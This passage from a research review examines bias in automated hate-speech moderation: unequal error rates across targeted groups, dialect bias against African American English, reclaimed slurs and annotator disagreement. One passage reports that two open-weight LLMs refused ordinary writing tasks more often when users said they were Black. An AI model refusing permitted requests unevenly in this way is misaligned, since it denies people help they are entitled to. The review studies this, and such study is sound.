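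| Service | Posts wrongly flagged, HateXplain | Hateful statements missed, ToxiGen | Hateful posts missed, *Social Bias Frames* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 51.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 63.9% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 33.2% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 75.4% | 55.0% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful. On a test set that is half hateful and half harmless, any two of the accuracy, false positive rate and miss rate determine the third. OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful statements. The other services' ToxiGen figures are consistent, so OpenAI's miss rate is probably a mistake, and Google's 35.5% would then be the lowest.

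Every service wrongly flagged at least two in five of the harmless posts in one dataset and missed at least a third of the hateful statements in another. Microsoft's had the worst combined result, with both error rates above 60%.

The errors also fell unevenly on the eight groups. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's also missed much of the hate against Asian and Latino people. The services were most accurate on comments about women, the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues found with BERT. A finding of bias against women in one system therefore can't be generalized to all moderation software.

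#### Word swaps and attribution

The researchers then swapped words in about 35,000 sentence pairs, using 34 matched terms such as "gay" and "straight". On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 compared with its counterpart, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Most terms for minorities raised the score at least slightly, but terms for Latino people tended to lower it compared with "white". This is consistent with the services' failure to detect hate against Latino people, since a word that rarely appears in abusive training examples adds little to an attack's score.

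The swaps had more effect in harmless sentences, which shouldn't be flagged at all, than in hateful ones. In a hateful sentence, other words have already pushed the score close to 1, so the identity term can't raise it much.

Google's service had flagged many harmless comments about Muslims, but swapping "Muslim" for the name of another religious group made little difference. Hartmann and colleagues suspect the cause was related words, such as "Islam", which their swaps did not change. A developer who corrected only the listed identity terms could leave much of the problem in place.

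In the attribution test, the researchers hid words from each misclassified comment and measured how the score changed. Of the 50 word groups that contributed most to Google's wrong flags, 26 were identity terms. The words that contributed most to hateful comments being missed included "lucky", "health" and "brave", so a friendly word could lower an insult's score below the threshold.

The researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Neutral statements flagged because they contained an identity term made up 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags and 6% of Perspective's. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's wrong flags. Implicit hate accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the misses, and attacks that used an unfamiliar name for the group accounted for another 8% to 15%.

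### Disagreement between language models

LLMs are trained on far more text than the older classifiers, so they might rely less on single words. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested four general-purpose LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with standard phrases. The groups included races, religions, professions and political camps, and some appeared under slurs as well as neutral names. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some" and insulted a named group, and most also called for excluding or harming its members.

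On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems agreed most about attacks on sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about attacks on people's education, class or interests. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2.

The two services differ less in what they would flag than in how they score sentences. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 on Mistral's service and 0.81 on OpenAI's. Mistral's service flags sentences that score above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40, so both would flag most of the sentences about Christians. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's. Their results probably do differ for many of these sentences, because OpenAI's average is almost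 exactly at its threshold. That difference may be reasonable, since most hate speech policies do not protect political groups.

The general-purpose LLMs gave both a score and a yes-or-no answer, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the score at which each model's answer changed from no to yes. That score varied by group. Mistral Large switched at about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for sentences containing slurs against Black people. An operator who used only the yes-or-no answers would in effect apply a different threshold to each group without having chosen any of them.

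The researchers also tested positive sentences. When these contained no slurs, most systems gave them average scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. Part of that gap comes from groups for which praise can itself be harmful. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes discuss the high scores under false positives, but many sites would want to remove praise for the Klan, and for them OpenAI's low score would be the error.

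The systems also disagreed on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was one against Black people, Claude's scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Filtering by Claude's scores would protect readers who find the slur hurtful in any sentence, but it would also remove comments by people who have reclaimed it, which OpenAI's scores would leave up. The researchers deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, so the results show what the models do by default. A written policy on slurs might bring their scores closer together.

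### Tests of models from 2026

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports the most careful recent comparison between groups. In September 2026, its researchers ran HateCheck on four current LLMs: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four were more than 95% accurate when hateful and harmless sentences counted equally, so by that measure they had largely overcome the weaknesses Röttger and colleagues found in 2020.

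The researchers then looked only at the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups. For each group, they calculated an excess error:

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%. When the same sentences named other groups, it missed an average of about 1.5%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The same gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two hateful sentences about women, which shows that the gap is avoidable.

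Many of the missed sentences were blunt, such as "Women are just so sickening." In their stated reasons, the models often described hostility to women as personal dislike but described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. Hy4's reasons followed this pattern in 22 of 30 cases. The gap for women remained when the researchers added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, even though that definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model then also missed more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition does not name.

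*Rating the Raters* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It estimates whether the group a comment targets changes how hostile the wording must be before an LLM labels the comment hateful. The difference was statistically significant for 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, and Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target. A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

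### Do the tests exaggerate the bias?

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and some of the apparent bias may come from mistakes in their labels. If annotators overlooked some hateful comments, software that flagged them would look too strict. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the comments counted as wrongly flagged, they judged between 2% and 13% of them, depending on the service, to be hateful after all. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

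Even on generous assumptions, these mistakes explain only part of the result. For OpenAI's service, 10% of the reread flags fell in the first category and 13% in the second. If all of those flags were correct, and the same shares applied to HateXplain, the service's false positive rate on that dataset would fall from 41% to about 35%. The rereading is also limited because the coders could see which words had raised the score, and their agreement was only moderate to substantial. Word swaps answer the objection better because they don't depend on labels.

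Another possible explanation is that the test comments about some groups are harder to classify. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* supports this explanation. In the full HateCheck set, the LLMs seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than others. When the researchers compared sentences that were identical except for the group named, those gaps largely disappeared, because they came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for certain groups. So current LLMs may no longer react much to a neutral word such as "gay" in a short sentence. However, people who use reclaimed slurs are still wrongly flagged more often, and on real sites they too belong to particular groups. The tendency to miss hate against women also remained when the researchers compared identical sentences.

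Borkan and colleagues found larger differences between groups in real comments than in template sentences, which weakens the objection that artificial sentences inflate the bias. The same groups fared worst in both. Templates are short and plain, so they reveal only strong reactions to particular words. Real comments mention groups in more varied ways, but their labels are also less reliable, which could account for some of the larger differences. Newer models may also have been trained on HateCheck's sentences, which have been public for years, and its results would then make those models look better than they are.

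However, artificial tests are misleading about how often these errors occur. HateCheck gives counter-speech that quotes an insult about as much weight as direct insults, and Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of that counter-speech. Its toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the more varied replies that Gligorić and colleagues collected. The two tests used different scores and versions of Perspective, but the difference in sentences probably matters too, because every HateCheck example of this kind repeats the attack word for word. Only an audit of a site's own comments could show how many wrong flags a group receives in a month.

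In the review that Vergani summarises, 20 of the 56 studies fully reported a fairness or bias analysis, fewer than the 25 that reported what their systems cost to run.

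## Unequal errors by who is speaking

Moderation software can treat a group unfairly by making more mistakes on comments about the group, which tests such as HateCheck measure, or on comments by its members, whatever the topic. For example, in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans use, "He be working out" means that he works out regularly. A classifier that has seen this grammar mainly in tweets labelled abusive may give the sentence a higher abuse score than "He works out a lot". A test that swaps identity terms would not detect the difference, because the sentence names no group.

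Bias against identity terms and bias against dialects can affect different people. A system that is too sensitive to the word "Black" may flag a white historian's comment about Black soldiers, while one that is too sensitive to African American English (AAE) may flag a Black teenager's comment about the weather.

Bias against speakers is harder to measure because a comment shows which groups it names but rarely who wrote it. Some researchers infer the author's group from the language, some ask authors which group they belong to, and others ask annotators to imagine who is speaking.

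### African American English

In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the two remarks as equally harmless (Sap, Card and colleagues, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2019).

They looked for the cause in two widely used collections of tweets. The 2017 collection has 24,783 tweets, found by searching for terms from an online dictionary of hate speech. Crowdworkers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive or neither. The 2018 collection has about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used a 2016 program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be AAE or "white-aligned" English. Tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the 2017 collection and "abusive"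 in the 2018 one. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its errors on tweets it had not seen.

| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: classified as offensive, though annotators disagreed | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017: classified as harmless, though annotators disagreed | 1.1% | 7.9% |
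| 2018: classified as abusive, though annotators disagreed | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018: classified as harmless, though annotators disagreed | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers were harsher on AAE and more lenient towards white-aligned English. Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because the 2017 classifier was right about 94.3% of the AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. It could be so accurate on AAE only because annotators had labelled nearly all of those tweets offensive. The classifier was wrong about 5.7% of the AAE tweets in total, and those mistakes include 46.3% of the tweets that annotators had not called offensive. Such tweets can therefore make up at most

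0.057 / 0.463 = 0.12

of the AAE tweets in the test. The other 88% or more had the label "offensive". The striking figure of 46.3% thus rests on a small part of the test data, but the imbalance also helps to explain it, since the classifier had seen few examples of acceptable AAE.

The error rates also depend on the labels being right. If annotators and the classifier both called a harmless AAE tweet offensive, it counts as a correct flag in the table, so the true rate of wrong flags could be higher.

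#### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether people judge AAE differently when they know it is AAE. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets from the two collections, with five ratings per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the text, the second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was instructed to consider the author's likely race.

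People who saw only the text said that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of AAE tweets. The share was 33.1% among people who also saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who considered race. The text-only group said that the tweets offended them personally in 26.9% of ratings, compared with 18.0% in the race group. Information about dialect alone made no significant difference to how often people were personally offended.

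*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of research on moderation and culture, treats the experiment as evidence that part of the problem is the labelling rather than the tweets. That seems right, since the wording of the tweets was the same for every group. But the experiment does not show which ratings were correct. Three-quarters of the crowdworkers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the study does not show how much the software would have improved.

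#### The same gap in five collections

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar test with five collections of labelled tweets, including the two above. They trained simple classifiers based on words and short phrases, because they expected any bias to come from the data rather than the design. They then applied the classifiers to 1.1 million tweets by users whose language the 2016 program consistently classed as close to AAE, and 14.5 million by users whose language it consistently classed as white-aligned.

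In nine of the collections' 11 unfavourable categories, the classifiers flagged the AAE users' tweets significantly more often. The largest gap came from the classifier trained on the 2017 collection, which labelled 17.3% of the AAE users' tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. The classifier trained on the 2018 collection also marked the AAE users' tweets as spam almost twice as often.

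The only significant difference in the other direction was in a racism category, which the classifier applied to 0.1% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.3% of the rest. Most of its racist training examples were anti-Muslim, and very few attacked Black people.

The two groups of users may have written different things. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison for tweets that contained the same word. One test used a slur against Black people, in the spelling that Black Americans often use among themselves, and the other used a sexist slur. The table shows the AAE users' flag rate divided by the white-aligned users' rate, so 1 means equal rates and 2 means AAE users were flagged at twice the rate.

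| Category and training data | All tweets | With the racial slur | With the sexist slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, 2017 collection | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech, 2017 collection | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Abusive, 2018 collection | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Hate speech, 2018 collection | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Harassment, tweets found with ten search phrases | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Sexism, tweets labelled by activists | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

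Most of the gaps shrink, which suggests that differences in vocabulary account for a large part of them. The exception is hate speech in the 2018 collection, where the gap grows among tweets with the sexist slur.

The effects can be unequal even when the ratio is close to 1. The 2017 classifier marked more than 99% of the tweets with the racial slur as hateful or offensive in both groups of users. But the slur was 15 times as common in the AAE users' tweets, so flagging nearly all tweets that contained it affected those users far more.

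The study compares how often the two groups' tweets were flagged. It could not compare error rates because nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets. Davidson and colleagues admit that real differences in how often the two groups write abusive tweets could explain some of the gap. But they would have expected more racist abuse from the white-aligned users, which would make the gaps for racism and hate speech harder to explain by differences in behaviour.

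### Swearing as an explanation

One objection is that the classifiers react to swear words rather than to AAE itself. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested this with 50,000 tweets that the dialect program had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They trained two BERT classifiers, one on the 2017 collection and one on part of the 2018 collection. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of the AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning and classified both versions.

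| Category | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, 2017 collection | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech, 2017 collection | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive, 2018 collection | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech, 2018 collection | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Grammar made almost no difference to how often the 2017 classifier labeled tweets offensive. It labeled 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets offensive, compared with 27.9% of those with forms such as "he be" and 28.3% of those with words such as "finna" ("about to"). Another type of grammar, which includes some double negatives, appeared in only 138 tweets, too few for a firm conclusion.

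So individual words matter a great deal, but the milder versions were still flagged far more often than AAE tweets in general. Faulty replacements may explain some of the remaining gap. When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The classifiers may also have flagged some of the substitutes as rude. For example, both flagged a tweet about a "dry ass" and flagged it again after "butt" replaced "ass".

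Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swearing experiment and broadly confirmed its result, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

Neither result shows how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing. Harris and colleagues reworded only AAE tweets. Replacing the swear words in white-aligned tweets might have reduced flags just as much, and the gap would then have remained. Davidson and colleagues' comparison of tweets with the same slur is better evidence on that point, although it covers only two words.

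People also disagree about whether a group's more frequent swearing justifies flagging its comments more often. In the 2017 collection, "offensive" means language that contains profanity, whether or not it hurts anyone. By that definition, the extra flags are accurate. But a word's force can vary by dialect. In AAE, "ass" often just adds emphasis, so a "long-ass day" is a very long day. Flagging that phrase would be correct on a children's site that bans all swearing, but a mistake on a site that bans only abuse. If AAE speakers use the phrase more, that site would wrongly flag their comments more often. Word choice is part of a dialect, so showing that a classifier reacts to words rather than grammar identifies the cause of the bias but doesn't prove that the bias is harmless.

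### Inferring dialect by machine

All of these studies depend on the dialect program from 2016. Its makers matched tweets that had a location with census data on the neighbourhood, then identified which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. The program therefore had no data on any author's own race. Many Black Americans do not write in AAE, or do so only with friends, and some people who are not Black imitate it.

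The program's individual ratings can look odd. In a sample printed in a 2025 study, it rated "Smh", a common abbreviation for "shaking my head", as 90% likely to be AAE. It rated "Roll Tide Roll!!!", a chant of University of Alabama football fans, as 97.5% white-aligned, although the team has many Black supporters.

The method may also be partly circular. A slur raises a tweet's toxicity score, and if the slur is more common in mostly Black neighbourhoods, it also raises the tweet's AAE rating. The program would then tend to select as AAE the tweets that a toxicity classifier scores as toxic, and leave out Black users' more formal writing. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the research, calls dialect recognition from written text "tricky and contended". It also raises the ethical concern that a program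 that detects dialect can be used to guess people's race.

Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, so this test did not depend on dialect inferred by machine. The group included 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people. The 2017 classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white people, a ratio of about one and a half. When dialect was inferred by machine, the ratio was just over two.

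The gap may be smaller in the survey data because the software reacts to AAE, and the African Americans in the survey did not write every tweet in AAE. It could also be smaller because the dialect program exaggerates the problem. The survey data cannot separate the two explanations, but they do show that the gap is not solely a product of the dialect program. They do not show how many of the flagged tweets deserved to be flagged.

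### Dialect tests from 2025 and 2026

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an older open classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English. For "identity hate" the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, a large ratio between two low scores. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05 for toxicity, so the higher average came from a minority of high-scoring tweets.

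Ghimire also reports that AAE tweets had a higher false positive rate at nearly every threshold. But the calculation assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and relies on the same dialect program, and the test does not control for swearing. It shows that a classifier still available for download reproduces the 2019 pattern, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

The models behind newer moderation systems may behave differently. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open-weight LLMs, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, more than 2,000 writing tasks about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests said the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others mentioned no identity but gave the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singlish, the English of Singapore. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the instruction was in AAE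 or Singlish, refusals fell almost to zero.

This result is about what a chatbot will answer, not which comments it would flag, and the AAE came from a single instruction that the researchers drafted with an LLM's help. Still, it suggests that safety training has made these models more sensitive to a stated identity than to a dialect. If that carried over to moderation, an LLM might flag AAE less often than the older classifiers did but still flag too many comments that say "I'm Black".

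LLMs may not have solved the problem. Haq and Saldías cite research which found that AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because the filters that remove low-quality and toxic text remove AAE disproportionately. A moderation system built on an LLM trained on such data would have learned the dialect from very few examples. They also cite a finding that reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on AAE texts.

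### Reclaimed slurs

A sentence with a reclaimed slur may be a greeting between members of the group the slur targets but an attack from an outsider. A program that processes only the text has to give both uses the same score.

Statistics about who uses a word are not enough to show who wrote a particular tweet or whether it is harmful. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues studied, the racial slur appeared in 2.25% of tweets by AAE users and 0.15% of tweets by white-aligned users. But there were 13 times as many white-aligned tweets, so the slur appeared in roughly 25,000 tweets by AAE users and 22,000 by white-aligned users. Guessing an author's group from the slur alone would therefore have been right only slightly more than half the time. Many of the 22,000 tweets may also have been harmless, for example if they quoted song lyrics.

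#### The IYKYK corpus

One approach is to ask the communities that slurs target which uses are acceptable. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, did this for three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. They chose 100 posts for each slur, mostly from Twitter and an existing collection of hate speech, and recruited 21 annotators from the affected groups. Each annotator judged whether the use was derogatory, whether it could be reclaimed, and whether moderation software should report the post. They answered the last question twice, first assuming that the person posting belonged to the group and then assuming that they did not.

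The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was no higher than 0.33 for any question about any of the slurs. Agreement was highest on whether a use was derogatory. Alpha was −0.025, slightly worse than chance, on whether a use of the slur against Black people was reclaimed.

Some of the disagreement came from missing background knowledge. One post used the slur for women and said they wanted "a lemonade moment". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. In other posts, the words were not slurs. The sexist one meant a female dog, or the homophobic one meant a cigarette, as it does in British slang.

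Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group does not make someone a reliable judge for the whole group. Their sample cannot show how widespread each opinion is, because they recruited through networks for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI, and only a few people judged each slur. But if even people with such similar professional backgrounds disagree, there is unlikely to be a single correct label for each post.

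The researchers also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's score for "identity attack". For each slur they calculated

average difference = (1/n) × Σ |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

Suppose one in six annotators would report a post if its author were Black, five in six would report the same post if its author were not, and Perspective scores it 0.80. The score differs from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.63 if the author is Black and by 0.03 if not.

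| Slur against | Author belongs to the group | Author does not |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores were close to what the annotators wanted for authors who aren't Black and far from what they wanted for Black authors. It scored every post with that slur at 0.40 or higher, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. The author's identity mattered much less for the sexist slur, which people of all kinds now use casually. The calculation treats Perspective's scores as probabilities, which they seldom were on real posts, so comparing the columns is more informative than any single figure.

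#### The November 2026 audit

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test possible replacements for Perspective. They compared Perspective with four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the WildChat version of Llama) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Each had to classify the use of a slur as reclaimed or derogatory. The correct answer was the annotators' majority vote, which labeled the slur as reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

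The audit measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A system that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time but have a kappa of 0, because its answers would not depend on the post. On the three slurs combined, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They did best on the sexist slur. On the slur against Black people, almost every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04.

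WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. However, its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted its verdict "harmful request" as "derogatory". Social media posts are not requests, so the result is little evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job, but it is a reason for sites to be cautious about using such a model on comments.

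The researchers then gave definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the models that accept instructions. GPT-4o, omni-moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse. With the definitions, only GPT-4o and omni-moderation were right more often than a system that called everything reclaimed. The models also began to repeat the definitions in their stated reasons, whichever verdict they gave, so those reasons may not explain the decisions.

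ShieldGemma's improvement shows that a better score can be misleading. After a statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy was added to its instructions, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have scored higher, with an F1 of about 0.74.

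The audit may make the systems look worse than they are, because the annotators and the models did not always work from the same assumption. The annotators decided whether a slur was reclaimed by assuming that the author belonged to the group. The instructions with definitions told the models to assume this too, but the first set of instructions did not. When the annotators made no assumption about the author, 58.5% of their answers called the use derogatory. Some of the models' early "mistakes" may therefore have been reasonable given their instructions, and some of the later improvement may come from the assumption rather than the definitions. The results for omni-moderation are also hard to interpret, because the audit reports written answers from a service that normally returns only scores.

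The audited models date from around 2024, and several are small. Today's best LLMs are much more capable and might pick up hints that these models missed, such as an allusion to a song. They still could not tell who the author is when the text gives no sign of it. A site could supply the author's profile or earlier posts, but the system would then be guessing people's race or sexuality to decide what they may say.

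#### Queer speech without slurs

According to Chance and colleagues, earlier studies found that hate speech models disproportionately flag LGBTQ+ people's use of reclaimed slurs. These include a 2024 study by Dorn and colleagues on the dialect of gender-queer people, whose identity is not simply male or female. Chance and Chang expect the problem to extend to "reading" and "shade", the playful insults common in drag performances. For example, a performer might tell a friend that her wig looks like roadkill. The remark contains no slur and the friend may enjoy the joke, but a program would classify it only as an insult. Their audit did not test such exchanges.

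### Accounts of racism

Besides dialect and slurs, descriptions of racism can lead software to flag people from a particular group. Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied real posts on a social media platform for neighbours. They found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent LLMs, were disproportionately likely to flag posts as toxic when users described racism they had experienced. The test comment about the guard in the shop describes this kind of experience.

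Both kinds of bias affect posts that report experiences of racism. These posts usually name a group, so the identity term may raise the score, and they describe hostile behaviour. The people who write them are mostly targets of racism, so the errors also depend on who is speaking.

Human users also flagged these posts for removal disproportionately often. The software's errors therefore cannot all be explained by a crude reaction to words, and a site that relied on readers' reports would still have the problem. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans were negatively affected just by seeing such a post suppressed, so the harm is not limited to the person who wrote it.

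### Arabic posts

A speaker's language can matter as much as dialect. The leaked Meta documents reported frequent wrongful deletions of nonviolent Arabic material. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab users for Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and received 448, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators then judged each post against Facebook's published rules and gave their own opinion.

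About 60% of annotators thought the posts broke none of the rules, and 71% thought the posts should have stayed up. The difference suggests that some annotators accepted that a post broke a rule but disagreed with the rule. A single rate of "wrongful" removals would combine wrong decisions with unpopular rules, which call for different remedies.

These figures are not error rates for Facebook, because people who feel wronged are more likely to hand over a deleted post, and the annotators may have shared the authors' political views. The figures also don't separate deletions by software from those by human moderators. Some users clearly suspected the software, since they began to write Arabic in an ancient form without dots, which they hoped machines could not read.

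Banning a single word can affect a whole language community. Magdy and colleagues report that Facebook had banned posts containing "shahid", usually translated as "martyr". Arabic speakers use the word for militants but also for civilians who die in a war, so the ban would have caught posts mourning the dead as well as posts praising violence. In July 2024 Facebook said it had lifted the ban, except for posts that broke its rules in other ways.

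The effects of language and politics are also hard to separate in the deleted posts, because most of the Arabic posts at the centre of the dispute supported the Palestinian side. Facebook might have removed them because its systems handled Arabic badly, because its rules on violent organisations affect one side more, or for both reasons. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need random samples of removed and published posts about the same events in Arabic, Hebrew and English, labelled by annotators from more than one side.

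## Whose judgement the labels carry

An error rate measures how often a system's decisions differ from labels that researchers treat as correct. Each label usually combines the opinions of a few people, who may disagree because they belong to different groups or hold different beliefs.

### From opinions to a single label

Suppose five annotators read the comment "Funny how clean the street got once those families moved out." Two belong to the ethnic group the writer means, and they label it hateful. The other three think it is about litter and label it acceptable. The table shows three ways to combine these labels and how each would affect a classifier that currently scores the comment 0.4.

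| Method | Label | Effect of training on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all five | 0 | Lowers it |
| Share of the five who called it hateful | 0.4 | Leaves it unchanged |
| Vote of the two annotators from the targeted group | 1 | Raises it |

A majority vote gives this comment the same label as a comment nobody considers harmful, so a test that uses such labels would count flagging it as a false positive.

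The share shows how much the annotators disagreed but not where the disagreement came from, since two careless annotators would produce the same 0.4. Some newer models keep that information by predicting each annotator's answer separately.

Majority votes do remove careless mistakes. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time:

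10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.94

But annotators' mistakes are not independent if everyone outside a group misses the same hint. Adding more annotators from outside the group would then only make the wrong label seem more certain.

Small groups rarely win such votes. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of 13.4% for the African American share of the US population. If a company drew panels of five at random from that population, 49% of the panels would have no African American member and only 2% would have an African American majority.

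### Annotators' identity

Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, recruited three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, which gave 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments came from a sample that mentioned African Americans, and another third from one that mentioned LGBTQ people.

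On average, the pools of raters differed very little. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The difference between the control pool and the African American pool was not statistically significant. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool.

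Disagreements between the pools cancel out in the averages. For about one comment in eight, the African American or LGBTQ pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. About 71% of these comments mentioned a social group, compared with half of those on which the pools agreed exactly.

One commenter complained that a news story had not mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters called the comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another wrote sarcastically that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill, not a terrorist, because he was white. All five control raters called that comment toxic, and none of the African American raters did. A classifier trained only on the control pool's labels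 would learn to let the first comment through and flag the second.

These are among the most extreme cases in a large collection. With five raters per pool, some splits would occur by chance even between two similar pools, and the study had no second control pool for estimating how many. But recruitment may have hidden some real differences, because candidates had to give the expected answer to at least 75% of the screening questions.

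The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's ratings. The LGBTQ pool's classifier was the best at separating hateful from harmless sentences in HateCheck, with an AUC of 0.79, followed by the control pool's (0.75) and the African American pool's (0.71). On the Civil Comments test set, the African American pool's classifier did best (0.91), followed by the control pool's (0.90) and the LGBTQ pool's (0.87). The African American pool's classifier was less likely than the control pool's to confuse harmless sentences about Muslims with toxic ones, but more likely to confuse harmless sentences containing "gay" or "queer" with toxic ones. Recruiting annotators from one group therefore does not guarantee better labels for comments about other groups.

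### Annotators' beliefs

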